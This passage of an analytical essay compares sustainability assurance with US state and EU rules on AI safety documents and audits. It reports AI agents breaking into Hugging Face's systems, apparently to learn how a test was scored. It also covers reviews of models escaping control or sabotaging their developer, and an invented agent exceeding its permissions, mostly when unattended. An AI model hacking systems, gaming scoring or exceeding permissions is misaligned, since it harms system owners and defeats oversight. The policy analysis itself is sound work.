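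The pattern is real, but it is weak evidence of motive. Fixing a faulty spreadsheet changes every figure it produced, large and small, and a client has a good reason to keep a practitioner who found a mistake. Even a correction made to win business gives readers a better number. The finding does make restatements a less reliable measure of quality, because a firm that wants to look thorough can produce more of them. Still, at least 85 of the restated US reports contained a change of more than 5 percent, so not all the corrections were trivial.

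Practitioners may also let larger errors pass than they would in an audit. Michelon and colleagues describe an experiment by Moroney and Trotman, who gave 82 Big Four audit managers a case with an uncorrected difference of 6.6 percent. The managers were more likely to call it material in a company's financial statements than in its report on water use. The researchers suggest that the managers would rarely have to justify their decision on the water report, because the report's materiality threshold was ambiguous.

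### Whether accountants do it better

In the international study, the odds that a client would correct an error were 2.08 times as high with an accounting firm as with another type of provider. The other providers, mostly engineering and sustainability consultants, did not seem to stop errors from recurring. *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, by Bentley-Goode, Simnett and colleagues, used data from 32 countries and also found more corrections among accounting firms' clients.

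In the United States, by contrast, Michelon and colleagues found that assurance by accountants and by consultants was about equally associated with corrections of errors, and that only assurance by consultants was associated with changes of method and very small corrections. Accounting firms had assured only 64 of the US reports and consultants 226, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect among the accountants. According to Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, a 2012 study by Moroney and others found that assured companies' environmental disclosure was more reliable, but that the assurer's profession made no significant difference.

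Some of the researchers have ties to the profession they are judging. Two of the four professors behind the international study hold chairs named after EY and Deloitte, and in their article they advise accounting firms on how to use the result to win clients. These ties don't make the result wrong, and Bentley-Goode and colleagues found a similar result.

If accountants have an advantage, it may come from their rules. IFAC's *The State of Play* (2025) reports that audit firms used ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, in 92 percent of their engagements on 2023 data, compared with 38 percent for other providers. When other providers used it, they applied the accountants' ethics code, or one just as demanding, only 24 percent of the time. An engineering firm that adopted the same rules might close much of the gap, and researchers will have a chance to test this under ISSA 5000, which is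 open to all professions.

### Narrow scope and clean conclusions

Nearly every large company that publishes sustainability information covers emissions, other environmental matters, social matters and governance, but their assurance covers less. Of the companies with assurance in 2023, almost all had it for greenhouse gases, 78 percent for some social information and 58 percent for some governance information. Only 56 percent had some assurance in all four areas. Nearly two-thirds of reasonable assurance engagements covered only greenhouse gases.

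Companies may be choosing the topics where they look best, but emissions also have the clearest measurement rules, and practitioners need suitable criteria. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. To do that, a researcher would have to compare trends in the figures a company chose to have assured with trends in those it left out.

IFAC (2024) advised readers that assurance might at first cover only some topics, at the limited level. The evidence for steady progress is mixed. Among companies reporting on greenhouse gases, the share with assurance on their scope 3 emissions rose from 60 to 76 percent between 2022 and 2023, while coverage of governance fell from 61 to 58 percent. Limited assurance made up 83 percent of engagements in both 2019 and 2024, although far more companies were buying it by 2024. IFAC's chief executive concluded in 2023 that regulators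 should commit to requiring reasonable assurance, but the EU has since dropped its plan to require it.

Negative conclusions are rare. In 2023 IFAC found 1,219 assurance reports, of which only four, or about one in 300, had "modified" (qualified, adverse or disclaimed) conclusions. None of the four was among the 674 reports signed by audit firms.

This is hard to reconcile with the restatements, which show that published sustainability data often contains errors. Defenders of assurance can reply, as with auditors' reports on other information, that companies correct most errors before publication. The Givaudan case and the drop in repeated errors support this reply. But conclusions would also be clean if the company left its weakest data out of the engagement, limited procedures missed the error, or the practitioner did not want to lose the client. Practitioners could show how much each explanation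 matters by publishing the number and size of the errors they had companies correct before publication.

### What practitioners and their statements reveal

Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria analyzed 337 assured reports from mining and energy companies and concluded that the assurance statements did not show that the checks were substantial or credible. In their view, the statements rely on procedural accounting language and have little to do with the issues that matter most in those industries. An earlier critical study, *Assurance Statement Practice in Environmental, Social and Sustainability Reporting*, found that managers had considerable control over the assurance process. Practitioners were reluctant to address their statements to particular groups, such as workers or neighbors, and these groups generally took no part.

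An assurance statement is weak evidence about the work behind it. A practitioner might spend weeks testing fuel records and then sign a page of standard wording, because the assurance standard prescribes much of the text and cautious language is less likely to promise too much. Those are reasonable grounds for the practitioner, but readers have only the statement to judge the work by.

Boiral, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Brotherton (2017), in *Assessing and improving the quality of sustainability reports*, cite research in which nearly half of assurance statements made specific recommendations to the company. Accounting firms were less inclined to do so than consultants, since the accountants' standard encourages them to stay neutral and keep recommendations separate from the conclusion. Accountants' statements may therefore tell readers less about a report's weaknesses, even if their checking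 is better.

Interviews with practitioners are more damaging, because the criticism comes from people who do the work. For *Ethical Issues in the Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2019), researchers interviewed 38 of them. Most of the ethical problems they identified fell into four connected groups:

- commercial pressure
- checks that are largely symbolic
- the mixing of assurance with consulting
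- familiarity with the client

Interviews can show that these problems exist but not how many engagements they affect. The profession responds with independence rules, which address the mixing of services more directly than commercial pressure. On its page about *The State of Play*, IFAC calls inconsistent or low-quality assurance an emerging "serious risk to investor protection and financial stability".

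### What readers conclude

Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria cite a 2009 study by Hodge and others, which found that assurance increased readers' confidence in sustainability reports, particularly when a recognized accounting firm provided it.

Readers' confidence in a report is useful only if it rises with the amount of checking, and it may not. In IFAC's 2023 data, 97 percent of audit firms' engagements provided limited assurance, compared with 63 percent of other providers'. Readers who rely on a well-known audit firm's name may therefore place the most trust in reports that received the lighter kind of check.

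The labels don't solve the problem, because providers use them differently. Many consultants follow AA1000, a standard from the nonprofit AccountAbility, which calls its lower level "moderate". The chemical company Dow said in its 2013 report that "moderate" under that standard was equivalent to "limited" under ISAE 3000. Michelon and colleagues suspect that even "reasonable" assurance from a consultant often meant what accountants call limited. Of the 290 assured reports in their sample, 59 did not specify a level.

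AccountAbility has also described assurance that covers how a company manages and communicates its sustainability performance "without verifying the reliability of the reported information". A reader who sees "assurance" on such a report would probably assume that someone had checked the numbers. So even readers who know the difference between limited and reasonable assurance could not reliably tell from the label how much work the assurer had done.

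Volkswagen is the best-known example of assurance giving false comfort. The company bought voluntary assurance on its sustainability report, and the practitioner approved the report. In September 2015, US regulators announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut nitrogen oxide pollution only during them, so the cars emitted far more on the road.

A practitioner who traced a claim about clean engines to official test results would have found that the two agreed, because Volkswagen's software had made the cars pass the tests. Researchers found the discrepancy between test results and actual emissions by measuring the exhaust of moving cars. Defenders can fairly say that the practitioner was not hired to test engines, but a reader interested in Volkswagen's environmental record would care more about its cars' emissions than about most of the figures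 in the report, and readers were not told that the assurance did not cover those emissions.

### Greenwashing

A company could greenwash, or present itself as greener than it is, by buying a narrow assurance check and displaying it as proof of good conduct. In the doctoral thesis *The symbolic use of ESG Assurance and its implications for corporate accountability*, Yang (2026) concludes that companies often use assurance symbolically in this way. The thesis combines a literature review with two studies of earnings management and tax avoidance at European listed companies. Yang reasons that a company sincere about its responsibilities would behave well in these areas too.

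García-Meca, Ruiz-Barbadillo and Martínez-Ferrero found signs that companies use better assurance to repair their reputation after press coverage of irresponsible conduct, but not in controversial industries or in countries with strict social norms.

The behavior also has an innocent explanation. A company that has just been caught out has good reason to improve its data, and better assurance is one way to do it. Neither study can show that the assured figures were wrong. Their findings are compatible with the restatement research, which suggests that assurance often improves individual numbers, because they suggest only that buying assurance is little guide to a company's character.

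### Assurance that the law requires

García-Meca and colleagues also tested whether the EU's 2014 directive on non-financial reporting changed how companies used assurance to repair their reputations. They found no significant difference before and after the directive. This is a limited test of compulsory assurance, because the directive required large companies to report but left member states to decide whether the content had to be verified.

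The EU's current directive is a much better test. It first applied to reports on 2024, the latest year in IFAC's survey. A company covered by the directive cannot avoid assurance or confine it to its best figures, because the practitioner's conclusion covers the whole sustainability statement. Some weaknesses of the voluntary market remain, since the company still chooses and pays the practitioner, who still provides only limited assurance.

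Reporting sustainability information in the annual report also affects who assures it. Most EU companies in IFAC's survey already hired their financial auditor, and companies elsewhere that put the information there overwhelmingly do the same. The assurance is then ready at almost the same time as the audit, without the four-month wait common in the United States. But hiring the auditor also adds to the familiarity with the client that practitioners described as a problem in the interviews.

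In a voluntary market, a company with poor records can put off assurance until they improve, so a rate of one qualified conclusion in 300 may partly reflect which companies took part. A legal requirement brings in the companies that would have waited. IFAC warned readers in 2024 that some engagements might end in modified conclusions. If the rate in these first reports is still near one in 300, either the companies were better prepared than expected or limited assurance rarely finds problems.

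Practitioners can also add an "emphasis of matter", a paragraph that directs readers to something the company has properly disclosed, such as a very uncertain estimate of its suppliers' emissions. Many such paragraphs and few qualifications could mean that companies disclosed their difficulties honestly, or that practitioners gave warnings where they should have objected. To tell which, researchers would have to read the companies' disclosures and judge whether they explained the uncertainty well enough.

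The EU's decision to narrow the directive also lets researchers measure selection. Some companies that had to report on 2024 now fall below the new threshold of 1,000 employees and will be free to stop buying assurance. Researchers can compare the companies that continue with those that stop, using the assured reports that both groups had to publish. If the companies that stop are those whose first reports needed the most corrections, then the companies that chose assurance in studies of voluntary assurance were better reporters to begin with.

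## What AI developers must publish about safety, and who checks it

Until recently, an AI developer could choose whether to publish a system card, what to put in it, and whether to let outsiders see the tests behind it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on AI safety documents, and the European Union has its own rules. These laws mostly list the subjects a developer must cover. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, and hardly any of the laws require clear writing.

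The three states use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. A misleading claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside these definitions.

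### California's two public documents

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has required each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased models from theft, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

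SB 53 also requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators complies by reporting that.

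The legislature found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" and called for mandatory, standardized and objective reporting. SB 53 does more to make reporting mandatory than to standardize it. Each developer still chooses its own tests, thresholds and layout, so readers may not be able to compare two companies' reports. A developer can also put the required summaries in a system card, and some cards are very long, such as Anthropic's 2025 card for its Claude 4 models, which ran to about 120 pages. The SEC requires companies to put a prospectus's risk factors where readers can find them, but SB 53 doesn't specify where the summaries must appear or how long they should be.

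Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the full text for five years.

No independent person has to check any of this. An earlier draft put duties on auditors and required audit reports to be kept for five years, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which scored the bill that August. The legislature left these requirements out of the final law.

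### The bar on misleading statements

SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans are the part of the law closest to the anti-fraud rules for securities, and like Rule 10b-5(b) they cover half-truths.

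The ban does not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed this exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. Section 11 of the Securities Act, by contrast, gives companies no good-faith defense.

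The LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* drew the objection that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject altogether. Lawyers raised a similar worry in 1997 about plain English prospectuses. The objection is stronger for interviews, blog posts and the parts of a system card that go beyond the legal minimum than for the required documents, because a large developer must publish summaries of its assessments and results. Researchers could test it by comparing what developers published on these risks before and after the law took effect in January 2026.

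An invented case shows how the bar might work. A developer runs ten tests of whether its new model helps people make biological weapons, and the model crosses the company's own warning level in one of them. The system card reads:

> The model performed well in our biological safety tests.

This sentence is easy to read and partly true. If the omitted result is material, the sentence is probably misleading, and the Attorney General could sue. But only the company knows about the tenth test. The Attorney General might hear of it from an employee, since SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks and report violations. No outsider has a duty to compare the test records with the card.

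### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with language similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

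The amendment to New York's RAISE Act seems to have removed an audit requirement, as happened in California. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* listed a yearly independent audit, with a published summary, among the earlier version's requirements. After the amendment, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California law.

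Unlike California, New York creates a dedicated regulator. Davis Polk says a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce some of its provisions, while the Attorney General enforces others. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office can adopt rules to implement the act. The office might therefore be able to tell developers how to lay out or word a transparency report without a new law, although a developer could argue that such a rule goes beyond the act.

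### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. Large frontier developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later.

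Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the audit's result.

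The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", and any material deviations, with reasons and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework
- the audit's methods, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest

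The lead auditor must sign the audit report. This is more than most readers of a sustainability assurance statement get, and a reader could use the report's methods section to judge how much checking took place.

The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks and transparency reports, including its ban on misleading statements. In the invented case, an auditor should therefore check the sentence about biological safety tests against the records and find the tenth result.

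The auditor judges the developer mainly against a framework the developer wrote. If the framework commits the company to withhold any model that scores above 70 percent on a certain test, the auditor can check whether it did so, but has no clear basis under the Illinois act for objecting that 70 percent is too high. A practitioner assuring a sustainability report would first have to ask whether the company's own criteria were suitable, a step the Illinois act does not include. A company could also protect itself by promising little. A commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to breach, so the audit may push developers towards the boilerplate that the SEC has tried to remove from risk factors.

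The act is vague about how much evidence the auditor needs, so two auditors could conclude that a developer "substantially complied" after very different amounts of testing. It calls for work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in the United States normally refers to audits of financial statements. The conclusion itself sounds like a positive opinion, which in sustainability reporting would require reasonable assurance.

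The developer also controls what the public reads. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". Neither needs the auditor's approval. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive a redacted copy. If a developer wrote a favorable summary of a critical audit, readers could compare it with the unredacted parts of the report, and the bar on misleading statements would apply to the summary. Violating the act carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

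### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI developers. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the first. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are free from the control of the companies they assess. As in Illinois, a developer may pay the organization that assesses it, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

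Designated organizations must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their own methods, governance and funding. They do not have to report what they found at any developer. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. That gives developers some reason to buy an audit, though less than a safe harbor would.

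The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. An auditor must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that the work followed the law. The public can report misconduct to the agency. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board will investigate complaints about them.

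Lawmakers relaxed one independence rule before passing the law. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore legally take a job there afterward, although a more general rule bars audits by anyone whose interests or relationships would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

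California will thus regulate auditors before it requires audits, while Illinois will require audits without keeping a register of auditors. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects the California laws to lead to audit mandates. Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act also had reason to expect audits, but lawmakers dropped them before the final versions.

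### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) contains the most explicit clarity requirement, but it applies to a different kind of product: "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Article 13 requires the instructions for these systems to contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information that is relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". Deployers are the organizations that use the system, so the duty does not extend to the public. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

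Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must publish a summary of the content they used for training and give companies that build products on their models enough documentation to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act does not require them to publish the test results.

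The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their framework for managing systemic risks and a report on each model. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material.

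Signatories also agree to have qualified external evaluators test their models. The main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when a signatory has searched for evaluators and found none suitable. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, so the European regulator may see much more than the public does. Illinois gives the auditor full access but sends the regulator the redacted report.

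### The rules compared

| | What the developer must publish | Must outsiders be able to understand it? | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety framework; a report with each new model | No rule on the wording; the documents must be easy to find | No independent reviewer; the Attorney General can sue |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, unless the new office adopts rules | A state office oversees the law; no audit |
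| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | The same, plus a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | Risk summaries must be readable by machines; the audit summary must be "high-level" | An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (criteria by 2028, register by 2029) | Nothing new | Not addressed | The state will designate and register auditors, but no developer has to hire one |
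| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Instructions go to deployers | Yes, but only deployers | Usually the developer itself; outside certifiers for some products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A summary of the training content | Business customers must get a "good understanding" from separate documentation | The AI Office, which can evaluate models |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter (voluntary) | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary to deal with systemic risks | No test of understanding for these summaries | The AI Office sees fuller versions; external evaluators test some models |

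In SB 53, the phrase "clearly and conspicuously publish" concerns where the document appears, not how it is written. The California and Illinois laws require plain writing only when a developer reports a critical safety incident to the state. The report must include "a short and plain statement describing" what happened. Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, so members of the public have no right to read them.

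Illinois requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format could help researchers compare developers, but it does not make vague statements more precise.

None of the three states has a clarity standard for the framework, the transparency report or the system card. A court might decide that burying a serious test result on page 90 makes a system card misleading, as courts can with securities disclosures under the "buried facts" doctrine. In California and Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the bar on misleading statements, so a court would decide this only if that office sued.

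### Reviews that developers accept voluntarily

Some developers already let outsiders test their models without being legally required to. Much of the published testing comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and from government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. METR says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and computing credits.

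In its report on GPT-5 (2025), METR examined whether OpenAI's model could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, copying itself out of human control, or sabotaging its developer. METR also reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models would commit sabotage. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR investigated the attack in August.

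| Review | What the reviewer saw | Who paid | Who controlled publication | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | The model, before release | Taxpayers | The institutes published their own report | Publicly known tricks got past the built-in safeguards in most of the US institute's tests |
| METR, GPT-5 (2025) | The model, its written reasoning, and confidential answers about its training | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave free access | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text | A catastrophe through any of the three routes was unlikely |
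| METR, Anthropic's sabotage report (2025) | Drafts and some non-public information | METR took no fee | METR published its own review | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and disputed some of the reasoning |
| METR, Hugging Face attack (2026) | Records of what the agents did, wrote and sent each other | OpenAI gave free credits | METR published its own report | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored |

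These reviews were more than a formality, since the institutes reported a weakness in a commercial product and METR disputed part of an argument whose conclusion it accepted. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its report, which it said was not true of any other report it had published. Readers can take that into account, but they cannot know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

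The Hugging Face case shows why payment is a problem even for a nonprofit. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which pay for the use of its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by its subject, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This was a practical choice, because nobody can read tens of thousands of messages quickly by hand, and there is no evidence that it biased the result. Still, a reviewer that depends on the developer for its budget and tools is in a weak position if the two disagree. Illinois bans payments that depend on the result, but that ban would not solve this problem, because a developer can offer less help the next time.

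A voluntary review is also limited to what the developer offers. METR could not require OpenAI to answer more questions about GPT-5's training than it agreed to, and the institutes had only a short time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The auditors that Illinois requires will have a legal right to the documents they need.

Promises made in September 2026 would go further. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to "embedded" outside evaluators, who would work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. Embedded evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, which a reviewer who arrives shortly before release cannot do. The drawback is familiarity with the client, which sustainability practitioners named as one of their main ethical problems.

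On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press (2026) reported it under a headline about companies agreeing to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk its reputation but face no penalty under the accord. All six companies may be able to say they have an "external auditor" before anyone has settled what the auditor must examine, and the label could then mislead readers in the same way as "assurance" on a sustainability report.

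### Proposals for graded audits

Miles Brundage and colleagues try to solve that labeling problem in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep and secure access to non-public information. They think publication alone cannot be enough, because developers have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting the details takes expertise.

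Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At each step up, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the developer's claims continuously, using methods that would work even if the company tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. METR's review of GPT-5 would probably rank near the bottom of the scale.

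Four levels would tell readers more than the two used in sustainability reporting. But a level describes how strict the checking is, not how good the standard is, so a developer with a weak framework could pass a demanding audit. Even level 2 would require many people who understand both auditing and frontier models, and California's register will not open until 2029. Brundage also has an interest in the proposal because he leads an institute that promotes this kind of audit, though the argument does not depend on his role there.

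Illinois could use the levels without changing its law. The act already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they saw, so an auditor could state which level the audit reached. Developers would have little reason to ask for a high level unless customers, insurers or regulators started comparing audit levels.

### Proposals for reporting test results

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies to develop STREAM, a standard for how AI developers describe evaluations in their model reports. It initially covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under the standard, developers explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people perform on it, and how the result affected their conclusion. STREAM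 includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template.

An invented result shows why these details matter:

> The model answered 62 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses correctly. This is below our warning level of 70 percent.

The sentences are short, active and precise, so they would satisfy most of the SEC's plain English principles. Now suppose that the developer's records contain more detail:

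| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 62 |
| Wrong answer | 20 |
| Refused to answer | 18 |

The model correctly answered 62 of the 82 questions it attempted, or 76 percent. If it would have done as well on the questions it refused, a user who got around its refusals would have a model that scores above the warning level. Readers also need to know how experts score. If trained virologists average 40 percent on the same questions, a score of 62 percent is alarming whatever the developer's threshold is.

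A reporting standard would prompt the developer to publish these numbers, which an auditor could then check against the records. It would also give the auditor a way to identify omissions, which the Illinois act does only in broad terms. Current laws require summaries of risk assessments and their results but do not define what a summary must contain, so the two sentences above might satisfy them.

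STREAM is voluntary and covers only part of what worries lawmakers. For example, it does not cover tests of whether a model could escape its developer's control. Developers helped write it, which makes it practical but may have kept out demands they disliked. It is also written for people who can already interpret test results. A legislator or journalist might still not understand a page that follows every item in the template, and neither STREAM nor the state laws call for developers to check whether such readers do.

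## How the three regimes could apply to AI safety documents

Lawmakers could combine parts of all three regimes in one rule for AI safety documents. Developers would put a plain summary at the front, as companies do in a prospectus. An outside reviewer would compare the summary with the technical pages, much as an auditor reads an annual report, and would test some of its claims against evidence, as in sustainability assurance. This combination is an inference from how the regimes work, although published proposals for AI audits support several of its parts. An invented system card shows what each control would add.

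### A summary that says "rarely"

A developer tests an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The test measures how often the agent exceeds its permissions, for example by opening files that the user has not let it use. Each attempt at a task is one run. In the supervised setting a person can stop the agent, and in the unattended setting nobody is watching. The summary of the system card reads:

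> The model rarely exceeds its permissions.

A table 60 pages later gives the results:

| Setting | Runs | Runs in which the agent exceeded its permissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 200 | 12 | 6% |
| Unattended | 200 | 41 | 20.5% |

The developer also keeps automatic logs of every run, which the public cannot see. The logs contain 250 supervised runs, 50 of which the developer discarded before making the table. The agent had exceeded its permissions in 20 of those 50. The true supervised rate is therefore 32 of 250, or 12.8 percent, more than twice the published figure.

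The four controls would probably lead to different summaries:

| Control | What the summary would say afterwards | What would still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Style rule | "Rarely", or perhaps "in 6 percent of supervised runs" | The unattended rate is missing and the supervised rate is too low |
| Reading for consistency | 6 percent supervised, 20.5 percent unattended | The supervised rate is too low |
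| Limited assurance | The same, unless the practitioner learns of the discarded runs | Probably the supervised rate |
| Reasonable assurance | 12.8 percent supervised, 20.5 percent unattended | Neither figure, but nobody has judged whether the rates are acceptable |

The summary is six words long, active and free of jargon, all features that a style rule rewards. A reviewer could object to "rarely", since the SEC's rule calls for definite, concrete words, but the developer could answer this by quoting only the better of its two published rates.

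A reviewer who compared the summary with the table would object that one run in five is not rare. The developer would then have to give both rates, but the summary would only match a table that is itself wrong. A financial auditor is in a stronger position because they compare management's prose with accounts they have tested, whereas nobody has tested the developer's table.

For limited assurance, the practitioner might ask staff how they made the table, recalculate the percentages, and compare them with the previous model's. If the previous model scored 7 percent, the new model's 6 percent would look normal, but the developer may have discarded runs last time too. Asking whether the developer left out any runs would be more useful, because an honest yes would oblige the practitioner to investigate. The result therefore depends on whether the practitioner asks and whether staff answer honestly.

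Reasonable assurance would probably catch the error, provided the practitioner starts from the logs. Runs picked from the table would all match the logs, because the table leaves out the discarded runs. Counting the runs in the logs would be enough to find the error, and even a random sample of 20 supervised runs from the logs would include at least one discarded run about 99 times in 100.

The developer might have a good reason for discarding runs, such as a server failure. But the agent exceeded its permissions in 40 percent of the discarded runs and 6 percent of the others, which would be odd if the failures had nothing to do with its behavior. Even if the developer proved that 15 of the 50 discarded runs, including five with violations, failed for technical reasons, the violation rate would still be 27 of 235, or 11.5 percent.

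Even careful readers could not have found this, because the usual 95 percent confidence interval for 12 violations in 200 runs is about 3 to 10 percent, which does not include the true rate. The difference could also affect whether the system is released. If the developer's framework allows release in a setting only when the rate there is below 10 percent, supervised use would be allowed based on the rate in the table but not the rate in the logs.

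All this depends on developers keeping their logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) gives an illustrative audit finding in which routine deletion had removed key data before anyone investigated an incident. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and independent verification. A rule would therefore need to make developers keep the logs of every run, including failed ones, and record when and why they deleted any.

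### Writing the summary

The rule should say who the document is for. The SEC had ordinary investors in mind, while the sustainability assurance standard, ISSA 5000, lets practitioners assume that readers know the subject reasonably well. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports on AI tests, asks for reports that people with different levels of technical expertise can read easily. One text can hardly do that, because a hospital manager deciding whether to let the agent open patient records needs the violation rates, while a safety researcher needs to know how the developer built the test. It seems more sensible to write the summary for a business customer or a legislator's aide with no training in machine learning, and the body for specialists.

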